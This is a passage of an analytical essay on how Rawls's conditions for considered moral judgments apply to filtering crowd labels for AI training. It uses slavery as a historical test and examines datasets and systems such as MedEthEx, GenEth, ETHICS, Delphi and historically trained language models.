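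Such emotions can be self-deceptive or rest on a partial view of the facts, and she asks only that people take them seriously and examine them. She suggests that an emotion is appropriate, and so worth trusting, if it belongs to a society in which everyone thrives, or helps to bring one about. She admits that this test is extremely vague. She also holds that subordinate groups generally see their society more accurately than dominant groups do, but someone would need to check that claim, among others, before giving subordinate groups' labels extra weight.

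Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, gives a more exact account of when anger fits its object. There must have been a genuine moral violation, and the angry person must know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying a meal would be disproportionate. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty, because it registers an injustice in a way that merely knowing about it does not. She concedes that anger often makes things worse for the person who feels it, but denies that this makes the anger inappropriate.

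Her argument supports keeping angry people's labels less directly than Jaggar's does, because she defends anger as a response rather than as a guide to what is wrong. An operator could not use her account as a filter without first deciding whether a violation took place. Bertram (2019), who finds her argument persuasive, points out in *Haters gonna hate* that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. The more sceptical *Reframing Affective Injustice* treats anger as morally ambivalent, since it can serve a righteous cause and can easily lead a person astray, and questions whether anyone should classify anger as apt or inapt.

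An operator can separate emotion about the case from other emotion by asking annotators what they are upset about. But given the disgust experiments, there is little reason to filter out unrelated moods, and filtering out anger about the case may lose many useful judgments. The case for applying Rawls's conditions to labels therefore looks weakest for the condition that judges be calm.

Hesitation is the other common reason to discard a judgment. Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote Sem de Maagt's example of someone who doubted that homosexuality was a sin when nearly everyone around them was certain that it was. That person would probably have been hesitant, so a filter that required confidence would have discarded their judgment and kept the prejudiced judgments of the people around them.

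Hesitation is also a sign that a case is hard, as Wright's experiments suggested, so filtering by confidence changes which questions a dataset covers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 described acts are easy to judge and 200 are hard, and annotators feel sure about 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If the operator keeps only confident labels, 760 easy cases and 60 hard ones remain. The share of hard cases falls from 20% to about 7%, leaving few training examples of the questions that require the most care.

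Rechnitzer and Schmidt note that several judgments with little credibility may together outweigh one with a lot. An investigator who dismissed ten independent witnesses because each was only slightly reliable would lose the strong evidence they gave together.

### Labels with no later adjustment

Rechnitzer and Schmidt want people to take self-interest, anger and doubt into account during reflection, when someone can ask whether an interested party nevertheless has a point. A developer who puts labels straight into training has no such stage. If the landlord's label stays in the dataset with no note that he is a landlord, nobody will discount it later. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's case for dropping the filter therefore does not apply to this kind of training, though their examples of what filters lose still do.

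They also allow a filter when people have too little time to examine every judgment. They think moral philosophers are seldom that short of time, but a developer with a million labels usually is. They add that people can justify a filter by reflecting on it, without first filtering the judgments they use to do so. A developer could do this once for the rule, even if reflecting on each label is impossible. For example, before excluding annotators who have a stake in the question, the developer could ask tenants and landlords what the rule would remove and look at a sample of the labels it would discard.

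Edward's argument about fear fails completely here, because an annotator who clicks "acceptable" has not committed to any method. Whether a principle will restore the missing judgments, as he suggests, is an empirical question that depends on what the model learns. Delphi's uneven output on the rights of poor and homeless people gives some reason to doubt that it will.

Kelly and McGrath's objection becomes stronger in one way, because ordinary training gives an annotator no reason to reconsider. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call the general worry the "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Objection". Vera alone would be a minor problem, since other annotators would outvote her and a model that learns from many labels will usually give little weight to one that fits none of the rest. But a lone annotator who is right would be discounted in the same way,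 with no chance to explain her judgment.

Developers can restore a little of the missing stage. Instead of deleting a label, they can record the annotator's stake, confidence and strong feelings beside it and decide later how much weight to give the label. They can also ask dissenting annotators for their reasons, show those reasons to the others, and collect the labels again. Collecting them again would help if most annotators had overlooked something, but not if they had understood the objection and rejected it out of prejudice.

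How much a filter must exclude depends on what the labels are for. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method suits grammar because a language works only if its speakers generally know how to use it. English speakers make mistakes, but they could not all discover that their grammar had been German all along. If a developer wants only to predict what the townspeople would condemn, their verdicts have a similar authority, and the filter needs to remove only slips. But if the developer wants a model that treats working mothers fairly, the whole town can be wrong, and someone has to defend a moral view about what fairness requires.

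## Slavery as a test of the filter

Real societies have made much worse shared mistakes than the invented town that condemns working mothers. Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery, and most educated Europeans accepted it. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes opposition before the late eighteenth century as a minority view that made people look like cranks. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so this is a rare case where we can check Rawls's filter against an accepted answer. The test is whether his 1951 conditions, applied at the time, would have kept the judgments against slavery.

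### Who had a stake

Ryrie describes people on every side of the question. The table shows what Rawls's condition on personal gain would do to some of them.

| Person | Position | Does the stake condition remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| William Knox, Anglican and slaveholder | Wanted missionaries to convert slaves, but thought newly arrived Africans stupid | Yes |
| Ernst Schimmelmann, Danish finance minister and slaveholder | Brought about Denmark's 1792 law against the transatlantic slave trade | Yes |
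| Quakers in Pennsylvania, 1688 | Denounced slavery without reservation | Perhaps: they feared that slave labour would cut their own wages |
| Jacobus Capitein, Dutch minister who had been a slave as a child, 1742 | Argued that Christian freedom was spiritual and left slavery in place | Unclear: he needed slaveholders to tolerate missions, and he took a post with the Dutch West India Company |
| Alice Curwen, English Quaker, 1676 | Asked a slaveholder in Barbados to let her slaves worship, not to free them | Probably not |
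| Benjamin Lay, Quaker, 1730s | Called slave-owning tantamount to murder | No |
| Philip Quaque, African-born Anglican missionary, from 1765 | Condemned the slave trade and the "cruel Bondage" of his countrymen | Probably not |

The condition rightly removes Knox, but it also removes Schimmelmann and perhaps the Pennsylvania Quakers, whose protest Ryrie calls the first of its kind in the world. And it keeps Curwen, who had no obvious reason to flatter slaveholders and sincerely believed that the only real freedom was freedom in Christ.

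Many other people accepted slavery without profiting from it. England was a leading slave-trading nation by 1700, but most British people had no stake in the trade beyond cheap sugar and tobacco. A mass campaign against the trade began only in 1787, and it collected about 1.5 million signatures in four years from a population of about twelve million. If self-interest had been the main obstacle, the majority who had little to gain from the trade should have objected much sooner.

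Mike Leake's *What Took John Newton So Long To Denounce the Slave-Trade?* (2021) dates the religious conversion of Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace", to 1748 and the end of his slave trading to 1754. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on his slave trading with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun seriously to challenge the trade. After 1754 he no longer had a trader's stake, but he still had a reputation and a conscience to protect, and Rawls's condition on immediate, personal gain would hardly have excluded his judgment for that.

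Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree across times and places makes this problem worse. Most earlier societies had regarded slavery, like poverty, as regrettable but inescapable, so in 1742 the evidence of agreement favoured Capitein over Lay. Later judges have overwhelmingly sided with Lay, but their judgments were not available then.

### The best case for Rawls

Rawls also required a fair hearing for everyone concerned, and slaves almost never got one. Slaveholders punished defiance brutally, and many American laws prohibited slaves from learning to read. On a strict reading, hardly any judgment in favour of slavery was a considered judgment, even if the judge was calm and disinterested. Slaves could not have been the judges, since they stood to gain, but Rawls would have required that they be heard.

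The judge would then have had to treat each interest as if it were his own, which counts against Curwen. Some slaves came to hear missionaries hoping that conversion would end their captivity, and the missionaries replied that they were offering something better. Rawls also let a judge deny a claim only on evidence, so a planter who said Africans were unfit for freedom would have had to show that slavery had not caused whatever he had observed.

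Hearing from the people affected did change some minds. Quaque became an important source of information for British abolitionists. William Lloyd Garrison, a leading American abolitionist, formed his views by meeting articulate African Americans. After listening to Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, Garrison wrote that he had never hated it so intensely.

But experience and sympathy did not always lead people to condemn slavery. Capitein had the direct experience that Rawls valued, yet he defended slavery. In 1828 Zilpha Elaw, a free African American preacher who did condemn slavery, listened to an enslaved preacher in Maryland and thought he showed "an undue anxiety for his freedom". She gave his wish for freedom less weight because she believed that salvation mattered far more than anything in this life.

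A strict hearing requirement would also exclude many opponents of slavery, because they had not heard from slaves or planters either. An operator who enforced the rule in 1750 would have discarded nearly every available judgment about slavery, while one who relaxed it would have readmitted most of the people who accepted slavery.

Someone also has to decide who is concerned before any hearing begins. Many slaveholders implicitly believed that Africans were not fully human, and some compared giving them communion to giving it to horses. A planter who thought this could hear from merchants, creditors and other planters and believe he had heard from everyone concerned. Others left slaves out less openly. The historian Burton notes that France's 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man set out rights for "all men without exception" but did not directly address slavery. Rawls refused to define competent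 judges by race or class, but his conditions contain no comparable rule about whose claims the judges must hear. He wrote only of the claims of "persons", and slaveholders could dispute that slaves were persons.

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* defines an interest as a need, want or liking that someone has put into words as an "express claim" before competent judges. This creates a further difficulty for animals and future people. A pig has needs but cannot make a claim, and a person born in 2150 cannot make one yet. Someone else could speak for them, as parents do for infants. But a farmer and a vegan would describe the pig's interests differently, and the pig cannot tell the judge which of them is right, whereas a slave could at least contradict a missionary who claimed to speak for him.

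### Anderson on what changed people's minds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that more careful reflection would have corrected the defenders of slavery. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she studies the arguments of American abolitionists and finds that even the Golden Rule did little to overcome biases rooted in racism and social rank. A slaveholder could accept the rule and say that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master.

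In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson explains how power produces such biases. Powerful people can impose rules on others who have little choice but to comply. The powerful rarely face criticism they cannot ignore, so they come to think the rules are acceptable to everyone. Many slaveholders sincerely believed they were doing right.

Opponents of slavery could be biased too. The French philosopher Condorcet thought that slavery violated people's rights, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most of those born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. Anderson compares this with his writing on women, whose rights he also thought society was violating, and for whom he demanded equality at once. The comparison resembles the paired experiments in psychology, with one man judging two similar wrongs. Condorcet feared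 that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy, so he could have replied that the cases differed, but his plan put the burden of avoiding that risk on the slaves.

Anderson thinks the actions of slaves supplied evidence that debate could not. Slaveholders wrote at length that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Yet slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not travel south in any numbers to become slaves. Slaves also broke tools and left plantations without permission. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Anderson calls such practices contention, in which people openly reject a rule and make it hard for others to carry on as usual.

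Anderson also thinks that people learn about moral principles by living under them. After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour would mean in practice. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that freed people's disputes over the terms partly corrected racist beliefs about them. In all these societies, freed people won more freedom than they would have had under the principles that many white abolitionists had reasoned out in advance.

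Her account fits British history less well. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains the timing of Britain's campaign mainly by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Ryrie emphasises religion: after losing the war, many Britons concluded that God was punishing them for the slave trade. A review in The New York Review of Books describes Kwame Anthony Appiah's theory that the decisive change was in people's ideas of honour. Resistance by slaves sometimes hurt the abolitionist cause. After the revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, stories of atrocities made British abolitionists look naive. When slaves in Jamaica rose in 1831, the British public was outraged mainly by the reprisals against white missionaries. Resistance clearly mattered, but its effect on opinion depended a great deal on the audience and whom they cared about.

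Contention can also serve a bad cause. French planters and merchants won wide public support with a campaign to defend the slave trade, and eleven American states left the Union after voters elected Lincoln. Anderson can reply that these people wanted to keep imposing rules that the slaves did not accept. That reply depends on her view that moral principles are those everyone can will together. Someone who rejects this view can still treat the escapes as strong evidence of what slavery was like, but needs a further moral premise to conclude that slavery was wrong.

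It seems that a group doesn't always have to resist before others will recognise its claims, since many countries have laws against cruelty to animals. If resistance were necessary, animals and future people would have no hope. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) applies lessons from abolition to the movement against animal farming, in which humans have to do all the campaigning.

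Defenders of reflective equilibrium could accept much of Anderson's evidence, because the wide version of the method already tells people to consider every relevant fact, including the fact that enslaved people ran away from their enslavers. Her best point against them is that people who benefit from an arrangement seldom look for such facts. This gives anyone collecting moral labels a reason to recruit the people a practice affects, and to check what those people do as well as what others say about them.

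### Fixed points and unknown mistakes

In a passage that Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote from his last book on justice, Rawls says that people treat some considered judgments as fixed points they never expect to withdraw. His example is Lincoln's remark, "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong." A person can test theories against this judgment and reject any that permit slavery. An American minister did something similar in 1860 when he preached that people should judge the Bible by freedom, instead of judging slavery by the Bible.

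But a judgment counts as a fixed point because people hold it firmly now. Many people in 1742 would have been at least as sure that a practice the Bible regulated could not be a sin, and they did not expect to withdraw that judgment either.

If they could be so badly wrong, people today could be too. Williams (2015), in *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, argues that this is likely. He points out that the Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they still owned slaves and crucified people. Most societies have been guilty of serious wrongs without knowing it, and we have no special reason to think ours is an exception.

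Williams also argues that there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose each of twenty practices has an independent 5% chance of being a grave wrong. The chance that at least one is would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one hidden error would make all twenty wrong together, the chance could be as low as 5%, so the argument depends on how varied the possible mistakes are.

The historical argument also has a gap, because people judge past societies by present standards. A Roman judging by Roman standards would probably have condemned modern society too. Each society could find the others guilty even if none of them had come any closer to the truth. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* (Linch, 2019) notes that Williams's argument assumes that morality is objective, or close to it. On that assumption, a dataset of carefully filtered judgments from 2026 probably contains some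 grave shared error, though the argument gives no way to identify it. Williams recommends making the search for such mistakes a priority and keeping enough resources and flexibility to change course quickly. A developer could follow this advice by keeping the original labels, including the discarded ones, and planning to retrain.

### Testing a filter on past opinion

Researchers have begun to train models on old texts, which might make it possible to test a moral filter on errors that people have since recognised. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. They further trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on the texts of each of nine centuries, and used the resulting 18 models as stand-ins for people of the time. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to about 5,000 questions.

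An AI system then learns from the stand-ins' preferences, century by century. One challenge measures how closely it tracks each century's values, and another measures how well it predicts later values. In a third, the system also influences the stand-ins, and the score depends on how their values develop.

Qiu and colleagues compared retraining the system on each century's preferences with methods that project the trend forward. In six comparisons, plain retraining and a relatively complex projection each came first three times. One of the wins for retraining was by default, because projection had left the model unable to follow instructions. They call the results exploratory and say that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical values. Llama 3 was also trained on modern text before it was trained on any medieval books.

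The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure moral improvement. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but two of their challenges score systems by how close they come to later values. Early Protestants had qualms about slavery but largely set them aside as their countries acquired plantations. A system that predicted this change would have scored better than one that kept the qualms.

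More recent projects avoid modern text by training models from scratch. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained only on text published before 1931. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that this matters because telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. They had 240 people predict the moral verdicts of either the pre-1931 model or a modern one. Those assigned the pre-1931 model became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed.

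Models trained this way can reproduce the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one produced made-up population statistics. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. Because the first prompt named the topic, the stereotype shows that the prejudice is in the model but not how often it would appear unprompted.

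These projects did not set out to test a filter like Rawls's. To do that, researchers could collect pamphlets, sermons and letters about slavery from 1700 to 1780 and record whether each writer owned slaves, lived off the trade or had heard slaves' testimony. The people recording these facts should not see each writer's verdict on slavery, or they might search harder for hidden interests among its defenders. The researchers would then compare the judgments that pass the filter with the full set and with an equal number chosen at random.

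Suppose that 300 of 1,000 writers had a stake in slavery and 10% of them condemned it, compared with 20% of the other 700. Removing the writers with a stake would raise the share who condemned slavery from 17% to 20%. The filter would remove some error, but a model trained on the remaining judgments would still learn that slavery was acceptable.

Researchers could also train one model on the filtered texts and another on the full set, keeping everything else the same. The talkie developers have already released a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation as their historical one, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. But talkie would not suit this test, because its training texts continue for decades after abolition. A suitable model's texts would have to end before about 1780, and far less English text survives from before then.

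Hindsight would still limit what such a test could prove. Anyone designing it already knows the accepted answer, and could choose the hearing requirement because it works for slavery. Testing the same filter on other changes of opinion would help, but there are few that nearly everyone now regards as improvements. The surviving record is also skewed, because most slaves had no chance to write anything down.

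The accepted answer about slavery might have been different. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says that nobody at the time could have predicted how fast the British antislavery movement would spread. If it had failed, researchers today might be grading old opinions by how well they anticipated a humane form of slavery. The test can also include only mistakes that people have since recognised. A filter could get a perfect score and still miss a wrong that has lasted because its victims cannot protest, as may be true of the treatment of farmed animals.

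## 2005 to 2025: moral datasets move from ethicists to crowds

The first machines to learn from moral verdicts were trained on very few. In the mid-2000s, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen built MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers on one kind of dilemma. They trained it on four cases whose answers reflected a consensus among ethicists. Fifteen years later, other researchers were training a model on more than a million labels from crowdworkers. Both teams said they were following Rawls, but they used different parts of his procedure.

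### Learning a principle from agreed cases

The MedEthEx team had already written a program that applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism by adding up everyone's likely pleasure and displeasure. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they turned to Ross's theory because utilitarianism could permit killing one person to save five, which conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions. Ross listed several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override, but he left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. The team wanted to replace that use of intuition with a rule learned from cases.

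In MedEthEx's dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores how far each option satisfies or violates the duties to prevent harm, improve the patient's life, and respect the patient's autonomy. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal gets the worst score on preventing harm and the best on autonomy, and the ethicist judged that the health worker should accept it. The dilemma allows only 18 combinations of scores, and four training cases were enough to produce a rule that covered the other 14.

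*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma with two options. One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. Leaving the driver in control makes no difference to avoiding a collision or staying in lane, and is 2 points better for the driver's autonomy, so the program records the case as (0, 0, 2). Swapping the two options gives (0, 0, −2), which the rule has to reject.

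The program starts with a rule that accepts everything and raises its minimum scores until it rejects the swapped case. Here it is enough to require that an action be no more than 1 point worse for autonomy. In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing in the way, and the ethicist says that the car should take over. That is 2 points better for staying in lane but 2 points worse for autonomy, so the existing rule gives the wrong answer. The program therefore adds an alternative. It now prefers an action if

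(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

where Δ is how much better the action does on a duty than the other option. After six cases the rule had five such alternatives. Roughly, it told the car to prevent speeding unless the driver might be trying to save a life.

If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then name a feature that distinguishes the cases or score them on a finer scale. This resembles the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles in reflective equilibrium, which Anderson and colleagues cite as their model. However, the ethicist makes many of the moral judgments before the program learns anything, since little is left to decide once someone has scored the patient's refusal as fully autonomous.

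### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or about 88%.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of the questions repeated cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. On every question, however, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

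Anderson and Anderson also held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. They expected such disagreement to be uncommon in the areas where people would use autonomous machines, because people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how they should treat one another. MedEthEx followed a similar policy, since an adviser can hand a difficult decision back to its user.

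How much this rule restricts a machine depends on what counts as disagreement. At least one ethicist differed from the program on 11 of the 28 questions. If the rule requires unanimity, the machine would have to leave those 11 to people. Anderson and Anderson counted a majority as a consensus, and by that standard the machine could act on all 11. The most disputed topic was refused treatment, the dilemma the team had built MedEthEx to handle.

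The rule does not protect against errors that ethicists share. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine had only recently moved from a paternalistic view of the health worker's role to one that gives patients more say. A panel chosen before that change might have agreed that the health worker should keep pressing the patient, in which case the program would have learned that principle just as easily.

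### ETHICS and the search for clear cases

Language models can learn from many thousands of cases, far more than the few dozen a panel of ethicists can discuss. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They meant it mainly to test whether a model knows moral judgments that most people share, and thought it too small to teach a model ethics.

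Most examples came from crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For the everyday cases, a worker wrote one short story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similar one in which the narrator does not. Workers first had to pass a qualification test, but it was meant to get well-written scenarios, so passing it was at best weak evidence of the reasonableness and sympathy that Rawls wanted in a judge.

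The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They then had other people check the examples and dropped those without enough agreement.

| Type of example | Who checked it | When the researchers kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties and short everyday cases | 5 workers | At least 4 agreed |
| Character traits | 3 workers | All 3 agreed |
| Which of two events is more pleasant | 7 workers | A majority agreed with every comparison in the set |
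| Long posts from a Reddit forum | Forum users, with at least 100 votes in total | At least 95% of the votes were for the same verdict |

On the forum, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One unemployed engineering graduate had pretended for a month to have a job, leaving home each morning to apply for jobs from a public library. The post's label is "clearly in the wrong". Real disputes like this are closer to what Rawls wanted than invented ones. However, the voters heard only the poster's account, not those of the poster's wife or the relatives who had been sending money.

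The 95% threshold is also less strict than it sounds. The researchers counted votes by adding up the upvotes on comments that gave a verdict. Anyone who upvotes such a comment has just read someone else's opinion, and one user can upvote several comments, so a hundred upvotes are much weaker evidence than independent judgments from a hundred people.

Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether people in another country agreed with the labels. Ten English-speaking workers in India judged each short everyday case in the test set, and their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The agreement is reassuring about the cases in the dataset, but the researchers had already removed those on which Western workers disagreed with each other. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, has the same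 limitation because it also excludes examples on which evaluations were split.

Dropping contested cases makes sense for a test of uncontroversial knowledge, but it prepares a machine less well for the Andersons' rule, because a machine that should stop when people disagree has to recognise disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models could recognise it, using about 1,000 forum posts on which voters had split roughly evenly. In one, someone asks whether it was wrong to accept a promotion without considering a girlfriend who wanted to move away. The researchers measured how often a model was less certain about a contested post than about a clear one. Guessing would give 50%, and the three models they tested scored between 56% and 69%.

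According to the dataset's documentation, the researchers did not save the unfiltered data, so nobody can check the discarded examples to see whether the dissenting workers had noticed something the others missed.

### What an agreement filter does to shared errors

Suppose an operator has 1,000 cases, each with a correct answer, and keeps only those on which the judges agree. In 100 of the cases, a prejudice that all the judges share leads them to the same wrong answer. In the other 900, each judge independently errs 20% of the time.

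With one judge per case, 280 labels are wrong, 100 because of the prejudice and 180 because of independent errors. If three judges label every case and the operator keeps only the unanimous ones, the independent errors nearly disappear. All three judges are right on an ordinary case with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The operator keeps 52% of the 900 ordinary cases, or 468, and only about 7 of those have the wrong label. But the operator also keeps all 100 cases that are mislabeled because of the prejudice. The table adds two other methods, including the rule that ETHICS used for most of its short examples.

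| Method | Cases kept | Wrong labels | Wrong labels as a share of the data | Shared errors as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per case | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 10% |
| Majority of three judges | 1,000 | 194 | 19% | 10% |
| All three judges agree | 568 | 107 | 19% | 18% |
| At least four of five judges agree | 770 | 106 | 14% | 13% |

Keeping only unanimous cases reduces errors from 28% to about 19% of the data, but errors the judges share rise from 10% to about 18%. Shared errors therefore grow from about a third of all errors to more than nine-tenths. The filtered dataset looks excellent by the usual measure because the judges agree on every item.

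A majority vote does almost as well as the unanimity rule on total errors, and it keeps every case. The unanimity rule discards 432 ordinary cases, and in about 346 of them two of the three judges were right. If an operator already has three labels for each case, requiring unanimity discards too much data for a gain of half a percentage point of accuracy.

The calculation assumes that judges agree more often on the prejudiced cases than on the ordinary ones. If they also made slips on 20% of the prejudiced cases, the filter would drop both kinds of case at the same rate, and shared errors would stay close to 10% of the data. If only half of the judges held the prejudice, they would often disagree on the prejudiced cases, and the filter would remove most of those cases. Agreement filters can therefore help against a prejudice that a society has begun to dispute, but they help least against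 one that hardly anyone questions, as with slavery for most of its history.

Training may make the problem worse. A model that learns from many examples can partly average out independent errors, because they follow no pattern, but it will tend to learn a shared prejudice as it would any other pattern. The filter mostly targets errors that training might have averaged out anyway.

### The noise audit

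In 2022, Mokhberian and colleagues tested two filters that do this kind of cleaning. The tests show what such filters can catch and what they wrongly flag as error.

The first filter measures disagreement about a text by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of a text's labels that fall in each category, and the sum runs over the categories. The entropy is zero if everyone chooses the same category and rises as the labels spread out. One tweet reported that Freddie Gray had died after police beat him. Annotators gave it two labels each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is about 1.75 with natural logarithms, which makes it an obvious candidate for removal. But Mokhberian and colleagues point out that the tweet raises several moral concerns at once. That explains most of the disagreement, although "non-moral"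 is hard to defend for a report of a man's death at the hands of the police.

The second filter checks each label separately, so it can remove one doubtful label from a text and keep the others. It uses a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each label on a text, the filter calculates a, the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and b, its average distance from the texts of the nearest different label. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the score is about −0.4, which suggests that the annotator chose the wrong category.

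Removing the lowest-scoring labels made a classifier more accurate, but removing the same amount of data at random did not, so the gain didn't come simply from having less data. However, the researchers had filtered the test labels too.

The entropy filter didn't help on news articles because each annotator had to highlight passages about one assigned moral concern, so many passages had a label from only one person. These passages have an entropy of zero, the same as passages whose annotators all agreed, even though nobody else had checked the label.

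The second filter would also remove sound dissent if an operator used it on verdicts of right and wrong. Suppose nearly all annotators in 1740 marked descriptions of slave-owning as "acceptable", but Benjamin Lay marked one "wrong". His label would get a low score because the description would be far from other texts marked "wrong" and close to many marked "acceptable". Mokhberian and colleagues recognise a related danger and suggest adjusting the filter so that it does not mainly remove labels from particular groups, or so that it favours keeping labels from minorities. Either adjustment would require the operator to know who the annotators are.

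### Delphi and Rawls

The researchers who built Delphi moved further from expert panels than the ETHICS team had. They wanted the model to learn from "people at large" rather than moral authorities, partly to reduce the influence of their own values. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries to an online demonstration of the model.

Jiang and colleagues produced Delphi's 1.7 million judgments from a smaller number of human ones, using templates to turn one judgment into several training examples. From the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, they also made the statement that it is rude to do so, with the answer "no, it is kind". About 478,000 examples have this yes-or-no form, and many of the remaining 1.2 million combine an action with different pieces of context or turn it into a question. The method helps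 a model cope with different wording, but it also means that one worker's mistaken rule can appear in several examples that agree, so an independent error can look like a shared one.

Crowdworkers also produced Delphi's score of 92.8%. For each of 1,000 examples held out of training, three of them judged whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and the majority decided. A prejudice they shared with the people who supplied the labels would not have lowered the score.

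Jiang and colleagues present this approach as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure. They describe Rawls as imagining a way to crowdsource the opinions of "a wide variety of people" by presenting them with moral scenarios and looking for patterns in their judgments. Rawls might have accepted many crowdworkers as competent judges, but this description omits two steps of his procedure, selecting the judges and then selecting among their judgments.

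The table checks ETHICS and Delphi's training data against his seven conditions on judgments.

| Condition | ETHICS | Delphi's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Judge will not suffer for the verdict | Probably met: workers judge strangers or invented characters | Probably met |
| Judge does not stand to gain | Probably met, though a worker may sympathise with one side | Probably met, with the same doubt |
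| Real conflict of interests | Short cases fail, but forum posts may pass | Mostly fails: workers labelled one-line actions taken out of their original context |
| Careful inquiry and a fair hearing | Fails: forum users hear one side, and short cases allow no inquiry | Fails |
| Judge feels certain | Not required | Not required |
| Other competent judges agree | Enforced, but only among a few workers or forum users | Mostly not required |
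| Judge did not consciously apply ethical principles | Probably met for everyday cases | Unclear: many labels come from general rules that workers wrote |

The ETHICS team mainly enforced the condition on agreement. Neither team tried to meet the condition on inquiry, which might have given people affected by a prejudice a chance to answer it.

Meeting every condition for a million labels would be impractical, but for a smaller set, developers could use real disputes, collect an account from each side, and ask annotators whether they have been in a similar position.

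### The case against averaging moral opinion

*A Word on Machine Ethics* argued in 2021 that training a morality model on crowd judgments was a category error. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) explain this objection with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that morality is different because there is no measurement to check the average against, and the average opinion often reflects the status quo. For example, majorities in some parts of Europe support discrimination against Roma people, and a model trained on their judgments could learn to approve of it.

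Even if moral questions have right answers that nobody can measure, as someone who believes in moral truth could argue, averaging people's judgments is not a reliable way to find them. The crowd's average was close to the ox's weight because some people guessed too high and others too low, but averaging does not cancel out a prejudice that people share.

Talat and colleagues also object to the labels. Delphi's output for "drinking soy milk if I am allergic to soy" is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but not really a moral judgment. They also found answers that seemed to rest on religious rules or political attitudes. A developer who uses such a model to judge whether people are acting wrongly would therefore get some answers that aren't moral judgments.

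Short descriptions are another problem, because nobody can know in advance which details a moral judgment will need. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when they read about them. The experiment suggests that labels on written cases may poorly predict what the same people would think if they were present, though it does not show which answers were better.

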